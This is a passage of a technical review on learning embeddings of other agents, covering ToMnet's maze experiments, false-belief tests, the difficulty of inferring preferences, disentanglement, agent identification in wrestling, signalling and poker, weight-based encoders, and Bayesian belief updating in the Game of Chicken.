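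Agents in each cluster used one of the two classic rules for getting around a maze without memory, following either the left wall or the right wall. The task favours neither direction, so the choice probably depended on the random starting point of each network's training.

These clusters are better evidence of real types than most, because they correspond to a difference in behaviour that anyone can check. Comparing the two centres shows only what ToMnet predicts, and a direct count of each agent's turns would have shown whether the agents themselves differed. Still, the example shows that embeddings can distinguish agents that a fixed list of types cannot, since nobody would have thought to list the two kinds of wall follower.

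### Fields of view

In the next experiment, the agents differed in how much they could see. Some were blind, and the others had windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 squares. With the bottleneck, two dimensions of the embedding represented the field of view and three represented the favourite object. Blind agents and agents with a 3 × 3 window were easy to tell apart, but the embeddings of agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows overlapped heavily.

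Rabinowitz and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the overlap. Past behaviour may contain little evidence of the difference, since a 7 × 7 window covers 40 per cent of an 11 × 11 maze and an agent that moves around soon sees most of it. Alternatively, the evidence may be there but improve the predictions too little to outweigh the penalty. Retraining with a smaller β would help to distinguish the two, because the groups should then separate only in the second case.

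The four favourite objects occupied the corners of a rough tetrahedron, a three-dimensional shape and the only arrangement that puts four points at equal distances from one another. Two dimensions had been enough for the same four favourites in the earlier population, so the number of active dimensions is not a reliable count of the ways agents differ.

For blind agents, the encoder returned the prior in all the dimensions that represented the favourite object. This is correct because exchanging the colour channels makes no difference to an agent that cannot see them, so a blind agent that "prefers" pink behaves exactly like one that "prefers" blue. Any other embedding would have incurred a penalty without improving predictions. A deterministic encoder would have had to assign such an agent a single point, perhaps among the agents that prefer pink.

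The recovery of perceptual limits is less impressive because this ToMnet also learned to predict where each agent believed the objects to be. The researchers took the targets from an extra output trained on the agents' internal states, which gave a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object's absence. An agent's beliefs depend directly on what it has seen, so these targets made the field of view much more useful to the network than actions alone would have. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that real-world observers rarely have such access to others' beliefs.

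### False beliefs and a possible shortcut

An observer that has learned an agent sees only part of the maze should also predict that the agent will act on outdated information. Psychologists use the Sally–Anne task to test whether children can make this kind of prediction. Sally hides a marble and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A child who understands false beliefs points to the original hiding place.

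Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for the maze. An agent with a 5 × 5 window and a memory sees its favourite blue object, then walks away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally go back afterwards. When the agent steps on the subgoal, the four objects may swap places. If the blue object's old position is within two squares, the agent sees the change and becomes much less likely to turn back. If the old position is further away, the agent doesn't see the change and turns back as usual. ToMnet, which was shown every swap, predicted both patterns in agents it had not trained on.

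To check that the result did not depend on a hand-made scenario, the researchers then sampled many mazes and compared behaviour with and without a swap, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Swaps outside an agent's window did not affect its next step. Their effect on ToMnet's predictions also fell with distance, but gradually, with no sharp cutoff, so ToMnet somewhat overestimated the effect of swaps the agent could not see. When trained on agents with different windows, ToMnet used each agent's past behaviour to adjust the range at which swaps affected its predictions. A ToMnet trained on episodes without swaps showed the same pattern.

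Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, object that a network can pass tests of this sort without representing anyone's beliefs. They argue that no task inherently requires theory of mind, and that training rewards whatever solves the task. In an experiment that several of them had worked on, an artificial agent learned to approach food only when a dominant agent could not see it. This looks like taking the other's perspective, but a simple rule based on the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food would have produced the same behaviour. They suggest a similar shortcut for ToMnet's false-belief test, based on positions and distances, but say they do not claim the network used it.

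The suggestion is hard to dismiss, because each agent in these mazes sees a square window centred on itself, so visibility depends only on distance. A rule such as "ignore changes more than two squares away" therefore correctly describes what an agent with a 5 × 5 view can see, and no test in the same mazes can distinguish this rule from an understanding of seeing. The soft edge in ToMnet's predictions is consistent with a graded rule about distance. A better test would use agents whose view is blocked by walls, so that an object could be close but hidden.

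Some of the results go beyond a fixed rule about distance, but they don't show that the network's summary of the current episode contains a belief. The range varied correctly from agent to agent, so the network must have inferred something like a radius of vision from past episodes. It also succeeded without seeing swaps in training, so it cannot have learned a special rule for them. When the researchers gave the prediction net another agent's mental state embedding, the loss for the next action rose from 0.73 to 1.20, so the network relies on its summary of the current episode.

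Aru and colleagues recommend training a linear probe to find where the network represents what the other agent has seen, then deleting that component and repeating the test. If the network still passes, it was either using a shortcut or didn't need the component. They also point out that adults often use shortcuts when judging what others think, so using one does not make a model irrelevant to human psychology. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) extends the concern about shortcuts to language models, citing work from 2023 in which small changes to the test stories caused a steep fall in correct answers.

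### One behaviour, many explanations

The blind agents are a simple case of a wider difficulty, which is that different goals can produce identical behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far it extends. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

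π = p(R)

The planner covers everything that turns an agent's reward into behaviour, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. An agent that always walks to the orange object may want orange and plan well. It may equally want to avoid orange and choose the worst action every time, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

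Observing the agent in more mazes does not help, since the theorem holds even for an observer that knows the complete policy. The paper's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any pair that reproduces the policy implicitly describes it, so the description of such a pair cannot be much shorter than that of the policy itself. Absurd explanations come close to this minimum. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the most rewarding next step with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does.

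A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength (for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine). Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this as a conjecture. They prove, for any reasonable programming language, that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of about the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

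Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a minimal set of them into the observer. *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields* (2024) illustrates how useful a strong assumption can be. It assumes that the agent has a limited field of view of a certain form and searches for the parameters that best explain how the agent moves.

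In the maze experiments, the assumptions came from the choice of agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each agent's reward themselves and kept only competent agents. With such agents, an observer who sees more episodes can distinguish a goal from a perceptual limit. An agent that passes a distant orange object may not have seen it, but one that ignores an orange object on the next square probably prefers another object.

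The theorem does not affect ToMnet's predictions, because all the explanations imply the same policy, but it does limit what we can infer from an embedding about an agent whose reward is unknown. This matters in practice when the agent itself changes. For example, two agents may have identical records of ignoring distant objects, one because it could not see them and the other because it did not want them. If both are given a wider field of view, the first will begin to pursue those objects while the second will continue to ignore them.

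### Why the dimensions line up with the properties

Even if the embedding contains the right information, nothing in the objective obviously requires it to store kind and favourite object in separate dimensions, a property called disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that it is impossible to guarantee disentanglement without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

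The argument is easiest to see with two independent dimensions that each follow a unit Gaussian. Suppose z₁ represents the field of view and z₂ the strength of a preference. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new dimensions are also independent unit Gaussians, but each mixes the two properties. A decoder that first reverses the rotation generates exactly the same data, so a learner that sees only the data cannot tell which version is the true one. Locatello and colleagues show that for any prior with independent dimensions, including ones without rotational symmetry, infinitely many transformations leave the prior distribution unchanged while making every new dimension depend on every old one.

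They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-separated models without using the true labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

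ToMnet's neat dimensions therefore need an explanation, and the most likely one is that its encoder returns a separate width for each dimension. The encoder's noise can then be narrow along one axis and wide along another, but it cannot be narrow along a diagonal. Rolínek and colleagues show that this restriction, which they assume people adopted for convenience, breaks the rotational symmetry.

The blind agents show how this could work. To predict a blind agent, the decoder needs precise information about its kind, say with σ = 0.1, and none about its favourite object. If the two properties have their own axes, the encoder can use widths of 0.1 and 1, which contribute 1.8 nats to the KL term. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the kind depends on the sum of both dimensions, so both widths must be 0.1 and their contribution doubles to 3.6 nats. The means contribute the same amount either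 way. The bottleneck therefore favours separate axes when some agents require precision in one property but not in the other.

This pressure disappears if the decoder needs both properties with equal precision, because the noise is then equally narrow in every direction and rotating the axes carries no penalty. That may be why ToMnet represented the three kinds of agent jointly in two dimensions, with no single dimension for blindness or for memory. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) derives a firm guarantee for linear models, where different widths make the solution unique except for the order and signs of the dimensions, but ToMnet is far from linear.

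Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their theorem, real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. ToMnet's training supplies one such assumption by identifying which episodes belong to the same agent. This helps to separate lasting properties from the circumstances of a particular episode, but it cannot separate an agent's kind from its favourite object, because both stay constant across its episodes. Since the random seed strongly affected the results of the image experiments, the most useful check would be to retrain ToMnet on the same agents with many random seeds and see how often the same division appears. Rabinowitz and colleagues show one embedding for each of their two populations, and it is somewhat reassuring that perception and preference occupied separate dimensions in both.

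## Imitation and identification in robot wrestling, signalling and poker

If we know which episodes belong to the same agent, we can also train the encoder to tell agents apart, which is a more direct objective than ToMnet's. Grover and colleagues combined this objective with imitation and tested both on agents that wrestle or send each other messages. An agent's recorded behaviour in these settings depends partly on its opponent or partner, so the encoder also has to separate the agent's own habits from the other agent's influence.

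### Two training objectives

For imitation, as noted earlier, the decoder predicts one episode, e₁, from the embedding of a different episode, e₂, by the same agent. With n agents, training maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ E[Σ log π̂(a | o, f(e₂))]

where the inner sum runs over the observations o and actions a in e₁. A separate network for each agent would need many episodes of every one of them and would be no help with a stranger. A single network without the embedding would learn only the average behaviour of the population.

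The encoder is much simpler than ToMnet's. A small network processes each observation-action pair separately, and the embedding is the average of its outputs over the episode. This average doesn't depend on the order of the pairs, so it misses any habit that shows only in the order of events. The encoder also has no information bottleneck. The wrestlers' embeddings have 100 dimensions, and the main pressure to discard information comes from having to predict behaviour in a different episode.

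The identification objective uses triplets of episodes, an approach that Hoffer and Ailon (2014), in *Deep metric learning using Triplet network*, developed for images. Two of the episodes, the reference r and the positive p, come from the same agent, and the negative n comes from another. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

L = (1 + exp[d(r, n) − d(r, p)])⁻²

The loss is 0.25 when the other agent's episode and the agent's own are equally far from the reference. It falls to 0.002 when the other agent's episode is 3 units further away and rises to 0.91 when it is 3 units closer. Minimising the loss moves an agent's episodes closer together and those of other agents further away. The hybrid method minimises the imitation error plus λL. Grover and colleagues chose the weight λ from four values between 0.01 and 0.5 by testing on held-out interactions.

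They call the method unsupervised, and it needs no labels for goals, skill or style, but both objectives require the researcher to know which episodes share an agent. Hoffer and Ailon specify that their method requires knowing that two of three examples belong to the same class, but not which class. A simulated tournament provides this information automatically, but a log of anonymous poker hands would not. Some later methods learn without any information about who acted. Using identity labels also assumes that different agents behave differently, so the triplet loss pushes two agents apart even if they happen to follow the same policy.

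### Measuring the clusters

To measure how well the embeddings separate agents, Grover and colleagues define the intra-inter cluster ratio. Let D(i, j) be the average distance between a test embedding of agent i and one of agent j. The ratio is

IICR = [(1/n) Σᵢ D(i, i)] / [(1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ D(i, j)], with j ≠ i

The numerator is the typical distance between two episodes of one agent, and the denominator is the typical distance between episodes of different agents. A ratio of 0.25 means that an agent's own episodes are typically a quarter as far apart as episodes of different agents. Embeddings that contain no information about the agent give a ratio of about 1. With 40 episodes per agent, the chance level is 0.975 rather than 1 because D(i, i) includes the zero distance from each embedding to itself.

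The ratio is an average, so one unusual agent can greatly improve it. Suppose four of five agents overlap completely, with an average distance of 1 both within and between agents. If the fifth lies 8.5 from the others, the ratio is 0.25, even though nobody could tell the other four apart.

The result also depends on whether the test involves new pairings or new agents. A companion paper, *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018), draws agents as points and their recorded meetings as lines between them. New pairings are easier because the lines already connect the two agents through others. If Alice usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Charlie, an observer can make a good guess about Alice's first match against Charlie. The companion paper calls a test on new pairings "intermediate" generalisation, while the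 main paper calls it "weak".

### Robot wrestling

RoboSumo is a simulated wrestling game between four-legged robots. Each agent receives 120 numbers describing its own body and the position of its opponent's body, and sets the torque on eight joints. A match that lasts 500 steps is a draw. Grover and colleagues trained 25 agents, some against themselves and others in pairs, and recorded ten matches for each of the 300 pairings. To test the encoder on new pairings, they trained it on about 60 per cent of them. To test it on new agents, they trained it on 15 agents and kept five for validation and five for the test.

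| Objective | Cluster ratio, new pairings | Cluster ratio, new agents | Outcome accuracy, new pairings | Outcome accuracy, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

All three objectives separate the wrestlers clearly, including those absent from the encoder's training data. Surprisingly, imitation alone clusters better than identification alone, even though the identification objective practically optimises the ratio. This may be because imitation gives an error signal at every step of a match, while a triplet gives one comparison for three episodes and little signal once the agents are well separated.

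For the outcome test, a classifier received the embeddings of both wrestlers and predicted a win, a loss or a draw. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the three outcomes were equally common. On new agents, the hybrid produced the tightest clusters but predicted outcomes slightly worse than imitation did (0.56 against 0.60). The five test agents have only ten pairings and a hundred matches between them, so the difference is about four matches. It is at most an early sign that identifying agents and predicting their results are different problems.

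Grover and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train new wrestlers against five opponents, with the opponent's embedding as an extra input at every step. Every version learned to beat its training opponents almost every time. Against five held-out opponents, the wrestlers with embeddings won more often than a wrestler without them, and the hybrid embeddings worked best. The wrestlers performed worse when given a random opponent's embedding, which shows that they used this input.

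Embeddings computed beforehand from the opponents' matches with each other worked better than embeddings computed from their matches with the new wrestler. The opponents were the same in both cases, so their embeddings must depend partly on who they faced. Grover and colleagues suggest that the encoder did not fully capture how the two kinds of match differ.

In the last test, the newly trained wrestlers fought one another, although the encoder had never seen any of them. After 1,000 training iterations, the wrestler with hybrid embeddings won 67 per cent of its matches against the one without embeddings, 61 per cent against the one with imitation embeddings and 57 per cent against the one with identification embeddings. Grover and colleagues say the margin is not very large.

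### Signalling

ParticleWorld is a cooperative game. A speaker sees the colour of one of three landmarks and sends a binary message to a listener, which has to move to that landmark. Both receive the same reward, which is higher the closer the listener ends up. Grover and colleagues created 28 different speakers by blocking one or two of the channel's seven bits (seven speakers with one bit blocked and 21 with two). Each of 28 listeners learned with only two of the speakers, so the listeners acquired different conventions. The encoder represented each listener with five numbers.

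The clusters were much weaker than in wrestling. On new pairings, the ratios were 0.58 for imitation, 0.50 for identification and 0.54 for the hybrid. On seven new listeners, they were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.85, so two episodes of one listener were only about 15 per cent closer together than episodes of different listeners. This may be partly because the encoder had only 14 listeners to learn from in that test. The game may also contribute, because each episode has a single target and so mostly shows how a listener responds to messages about one colour. Two episodes with different targets may have little in common even if the listener is the same.

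The embeddings were still somewhat useful despite their weak clusters. The researchers trained new speakers that received the listener's embedding, but no method produced a useful speaker when training with all 28 listeners at once. They therefore kept the 14 listeners that had earned the highest rewards and used six for training, four for validation and four for testing.

| Speaker | Reward with training listeners | Reward with test listeners |
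|---|---|---|
| Without embeddings | −11.66 | −18.99 |
| Imitation | −11.68 | −17.75 |
| Identification | −11.68 | −17.68 |
| Hybrid | −11.77 | −17.20 |

The speaker without embeddings scored 7.33 points lower with unfamiliar listeners than with familiar ones, and the hybrid embeddings recovered 1.79 of those points, about a quarter. The identification embeddings had the best cluster ratios in this game, but the hybrid embeddings scored higher. The ranking is uncertain because there were only four test listeners, but tighter clusters evidently do not guarantee more useful embeddings.

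### Poker players and a contrastive loss

*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) re-implements the hybrid method and compares it with several others on larger populations, mainly in two simplified forms of poker. In Kuhn poker, the deck has three cards, each player holds one, and there is a single round of betting with a fixed bet. Players can face 12 information states, which are distinct situations as seen by the player whose turn it is. Leduc poker has a six-card deck, a shared card, two rounds of betting and 936 information states.

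Most of the agents are neural networks with random weights that were never trained to play. The usual random weights produced almost identical players. Holding a Jack, they checked (declined to bet) with an average probability of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Wang and colleagues used larger weights and random biases in the last layer, which raised the standard deviation to 0.31. Each resulting agent has a stable pattern of play but no goal. The encoders trained on 500 of these agents, and the tests used another 500.

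The new encoder in the comparison reads trajectories with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It trains with a contrastive loss called NT-Xent, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used for images. A related loss can identify human chess players from their moves. For two trajectories i and j by the same agent, the loss is

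ℓ(i, j) = −log (exp[sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t] / Σₖ exp[sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t]), with k ≠ i

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and t is a temperature. A batch contains 16 agents with two trajectories each, so the sum has 31 terms, one for the agent's other trajectory and 30 for other agents. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is log 31, or 3.4 nats.

The temperature t controls how much the most similar strangers dominate the sum. At t = 1, a stranger with a similarity of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one with 0.5, and at t = 0.1 it counts 55 times as much. Training at a low temperature therefore concentrates on agents that are hard to tell apart. The triplet loss instead compares each agent with one randomly chosen stranger, which is often easy to distinguish.

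A contrastive encoder can succeed by using anything that the two members of a pair share. Chen and colleagues made their pairs by cropping the same photograph twice, and found that the distribution of colours alone was enough to match the crops. Distorting the colours removed this shortcut and improved the representations. Wang and colleagues similarly recorded an agent's two trajectories against different opponents, so that the encoder would not match them by the opponent's habits. Unlike crops, which are known to come from the same photograph, poker trajectories can be paired only if someone knows who played them.

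Wang and colleagues define five tasks for frozen embeddings:

- Task A is to predict an agent's average payoff against an opponent that chooses its actions at random.
- Task B is to predict the average payoff when two given agents play each other.
- Task C is to predict how much the best possible opponent would win from an agent.
- Task D is to train a player that receives an opponent's embedding and has to exploit that opponent immediately.
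- Task E is to identify which of 500 agents produced a new trajectory, given five earlier trajectories of each.

Linear probes make the predictions in tasks A to C. A probe's score is the percentage by which its squared error is lower than the squared error of always predicting the average payoff.

In task B, the probe receives the two players' embeddings side by side, so its prediction is w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + b, one term for each player and a constant. This sum cannot represent how particular strategies interact, which is what Wang and colleagues intend the task to show. If three agents always played rock, paper and scissors respectively, each would beat one of the others and lose to the other, but the best such sum would predict a draw every time. The scores therefore mostly measure whether the embeddings show which players are generally strong and which are weak.

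The next table compares the contrastive encoder with the hybrid encoder of Grover and colleagues, using linear classifiers for identification. It includes two larger games that Wang and colleagues tested in less detail. One is a bluffing game with dice, and the other is a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves.

| Game | Identified, contrastive | Identified, hybrid | Error cut against random opponent, contrastive | Error cut against random opponent, hybrid | Error cut for pairs, contrastive | Error cut for pairs, hybrid |
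|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 47.9% | 25.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Leduc poker | 57.8% | 38.9% | 27.8% | 32.3% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Liar's Dice | 89.5% | 76.6% | 56.6% | 67.2% | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 97.5% | 95.8% | 9.0% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Random guessing would identify the right agent 0.2 per cent of the time, so both encoders recognise individuals very well, including agents not used in training. A single hand of Kuhn poker can unfold in fewer than fifty ways from one player's point of view, which is too few to identify half of 500 agents, so each trajectory presumably covers many hands.

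In every game, the contrastive encoder identifies more agents and the hybrid encoder predicts payoffs better. The payoff result is less secure in Leduc poker, where the hybrid encoder predicted better in all three repetitions of the task with pairs but in only two of three against the random opponent. The contrastive encoder's 9.0 per cent in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe also looks odd beside its 43.0 per cent for pairs. Part of that gap may be due to the probe, which has only a few hundred examples to fit 128 weights for single agents but many more for pairs.

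A complete table of an agent's action probabilities is a useful comparison because it fully describes the policy. In Kuhn poker, the table has 24 numbers and reduces the error for pairs by 78.0 per cent, much more than either encoder. In Leduc poker, it has 2,808 numbers, far more than the number of agents available to fit a probe, and reduces the error against the random opponent by only 22.0 per cent. The 128-number embeddings do better in Leduc because they leave out most of what the probe would overfit.

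These results come from random players, and strategic players are harder. Wang and colleagues also built a population in which each new agent trained to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. In Kuhn poker, the contrastive encoder reduced the error by 20.4 per cent against the random opponent for this population, compared with 71.1 per cent for random players.

Another method trains the embeddings and the policies together. A single network plays for every agent in the population, and one of its inputs is a vector that specifies which agent to play. Wang and colleagues made new agents by mixing the vectors of two existing ones. These vectors reduced the error in task C by 19.3 per cent in Kuhn poker and 79.5 per cent in Leduc poker. In task D, a player that received them won an average of 0.26 out of a possible 0.92 in Leduc poker, compared with 0.08 with random vectors. The scores are not comparable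 with the others because the population is different. More importantly for an observer, the vector is an input that produces the behaviour, and the method has no encoder that could infer an unfamiliar agent's vector from its play.

### Recognising a player and predicting its winnings

In Kuhn poker, a habit can identify a player without affecting its average winnings. Suppose the first player holds a King, the highest card, and the opponent chooses every action with probability one half. If the player bets, the opponent either folds and loses 1 chip or calls and loses 2, so the player wins 1.5 chips on average. Checking and then calling any bet also wins 1.5 on average. A player who always bets a King is therefore easy to distinguish from one who always checks and calls, even though they win the same amount on average. If the player instead checks and then folds to a bet, the average drops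 to zero. Predicting the player's payoff therefore requires knowing whether it folds after checking, but not whether it bets or checks and calls, while both habits help identify the player.

Contrastive training also magnifies small but reliable differences between players that imitation training can ignore. Suppose two otherwise identical players bluff with a Jack 30 and 32 per cent of the time. If the decoder predicts 32 per cent for both, the imitation error rises by less than 0.001 nats per decision, so imitation training can give them the same embedding. The contrastive loss penalises this heavily. Whenever both players are in a batch, the other player's two trajectories match as well as the player's own, and the loss is at least log 3, or 1.1 nats. Nothing in contrastive training favours placing players with similar winnings close together.

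Imitation does not single out profitable habits either. Wang and colleagues suggest that it has an advantage because the embedding has to encode action probabilities, and payoffs follow from those probabilities. They also point out that the contrastive loss compares only the directions of the vectors, so it discards any information in their lengths. The choice of loss made little difference for broad style. The two encoders scored 56.0 and 56.3 per cent at sorting Leduc players into five levels of aggression.

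However, the two methods differ in their encoders as well as their losses. The contrastive encoder is a transformer that receives the order of events and the rewards, while the hybrid encoder averages over observation-action pairs. Some of the advantage in identification may come from the transformer. Training each encoder with each loss would separate the two effects.

There is also evidence that the ranking does not hold everywhere. In *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020) gave policy embeddings to a network that estimates how much reward a simulated robot will earn, a task close to payoff prediction. Contrastive training worked slightly better overall than training the embedding to recover the policy's actions. The policies were successive versions of one learner, and the network's prediction error could also shape the embeddings.

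Recognising an opponent is also not enough to exploit it. Wang and colleagues took 50 new opponents and a library of 450 agents whose results against one another were known. For each opponent, they estimated every library agent's payoff from its results against agents similar to that opponent, then chose the agent with the highest estimate. They measured similarity between contrastive embeddings. In Leduc poker, this method earned 0.935 per game. Choosing agents by their average results earned 0.923, and a perfect choice would have earned 1.899, so the embeddings closed about 1 per cent of the gap between those two scores. In Liar's Dice, they closed about 4 per cent.

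Wang and colleagues then trained a linear map of the embeddings so that similar vectors would mean similar payoffs. This did not improve the choices, and they concluded that the embeddings lack the necessary information. That conclusion seems too strong. The map reached a correlation of 0.70 with true payoff similarity on the agents used to fit it, so it may have overfitted, and a nonlinear method might extract more information.

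One suggestion is to train embeddings on payoffs directly. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar by training an embedding to carry information about the player's own future rewards. In some of their environments, this embedding was more informative than ones that predict the opponent's actions or the future state. No single target was best in every environment, but a learned mixture of targets gave steadier results across several games, including Kuhn poker. The right content for an opponent embedding seems to depend on the game as well as on the opponent.

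### Why compressing raw weights failed

When an agent is a neural network, its weights completely determine its behaviour, so compressing them is one way to try to get an embedding. Wang and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, which passes the list of weights W through a narrow layer and minimises the reconstruction error ‖W − g(f(W))‖². Against the random opponent, the resulting embeddings reduced the payoff error by 0.0 per cent in both poker games. For pairs of players, predictions made with the embeddings were less accurate than predicting the average payoff every time.

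Part of the reason is that most networks in the population have random weights, which leave little structure to compress. Each poker network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons, so the connections between those layers alone have 131,072 weights. If these all varied independently and equally, a linear encoder with 128 dimensions could preserve only 0.1 per cent of their variance. But the autoencoder also failed on the population of trained Kuhn players, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

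A further problem is that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, and shuffling them together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives the transformation as

Wᵢ → Pᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ Pᵢᵀ, bᵢ → Pᵢ₊₁ bᵢ

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of layer i, and each P is a matrix that reorders neurons (the inputs and outputs keep their order). A layer of 256 neurons has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ orderings. The autoencoder's loss treats all of them as different agents, and also counts an error in an unimportant weight as heavily as an equal error in one that decides whether the agent folds.

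Wang and colleagues tried to correct this with a functional encoder, which has the same architecture but uses the KL divergence between the actions of the original and reconstructed networks as its loss, so the exact weights no longer matter. Its embeddings were no better at predicting payoffs, with reductions of 0.0 per cent against the random opponent and at most 0.3 per cent for pairs. The encoder still took the flattened list of weights as input and had to learn which orderings were equivalent. Wang and colleagues trained it on only 2 per cent of the data in Leduc poker, but using all the data in Kuhn poker gave the same result.

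Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, tested whether an encoder that ignores the order of neurons solves the problem. They trained 1,000 small networks to generate strings from artificial languages, compressed each into 16 numbers, and had another network imitate it from those numbers. An encoder of flattened weights had an error of 0.045, even with randomly reordered copies in its training data. An encoder built to ignore exactly the reorderings that don't change a network's behaviour did no better, with an error of 0.046.

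The error fell to 0.023 when the encoder fed the network a fixed set of learned test inputs and read its responses, and to 0.015 when each input could depend on earlier responses. Such an encoder cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways, which is an advantage when describing behaviour. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) describes a similar technique called policy fingerprinting, in which training selects the situations where an agent's actions are most revealing. An observer with only past episodes can use only the situations the agent happened to meet.

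Weights can be a useful source with a suitable encoder. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) describes encoders that respect permutation symmetry as the current state of the art for learning from the weights of simple networks. Tang and colleagues processed each neuron's weights in the same way and pooled the results within each layer. On a simulated walking task, raw weights lowered the learner's reward from 1,505 to 317, while the pooled encoder raised it to between 1,856 and 2,044. Overall, the pooled encoder did slightly better than encoders that used states and actions.

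*Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (2025) reports the reverse of the poker result. Raw weights predicted a policy's value well enough to train good policies, but a description of the policy by its actions in 200 learned situations did not. Raw weights are probably easier to use when the policies are variants of one another and their neurons keep the same places. The poker networks each started from unrelated random weights, so the weight in a given position meant something different for every agent.

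## Inferring partners and opponents during play

A player that meets a stranger has to act from the first move, when its rewards already count, whereas an observer in a maze task can wait for more evidence without losing anything. The player's moves also affect what it learns, since some provoke more revealing responses than others. Researchers call the cooperative version of this problem ad hoc teamwork.

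### A belief that changes with every move

In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) train such a player with a method called MeLIBA. The player's belief about the other agent is a Gaussian distribution over an embedding, and a recurrent encoder updates it at every step. The embedding has two parts, an idea borrowed from ToMnet. The permanent part, m, represents the agent's lasting type. The temporary part, mₜ, represents its current state, such as how often others have cooperated with it so far.

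The encoder trains on a variational bound. Let z stand for both parts together, let u be the other agent's future actions, and let qₜ be the player's belief at step t. If the player relied on its belief from one step earlier, it would give those actions the probability

p(u) = ∫ p(u | z) qₜ₋₁(z) dz

Multiplying and dividing by the new belief qₜ turns the integral into an average over qₜ. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

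log p(u) ≥ E[log p(u | z)] − KL(qₜ(z) ‖ qₜ₋₁(z))

Like the standard bound, this is a reconstruction term minus a KL penalty, but the encoder receives the past and the decoder predicts the future. The prior is a unit Gaussian at the first step and the previous belief at every later step, so the penalty applies to changes in belief.

In one dimension, moving from the unit Gaussian to a belief with mean 1 and width 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.82 nats under this prior. If the belief then stays the same, the penalty is zero, whereas a fixed prior would add 0.82 nats at every later step. The penalty for reversing a confident belief is much larger: moving the mean from 1 to −1 with a width of 0.1 adds 200 nats, or 10 after applying the weight of 0.05 that Zintgraf and colleagues used. This prior therefore suits agents whose type stays the same throughout a game.

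The policy receives the mean and width of the belief along with the state of the game. The width matters because an uncertain player may want to make a low-reward move that reveals more about the other agent, while a confident player has no reason to. Rewards train the policy but not the encoder, which learns only from predicting the other agent's actions.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8. A game lasts 13 rounds. Depending on its type, the opponent swerves after the player has swerved one, two or three times in a row. The best strategy is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals its type. After that, the player should swerve just often enough to make the opponent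 swerve again, and go straight when it does. This earns 8 points every two rounds against the type that requires one swerve, and every four rounds against the type that requires three.

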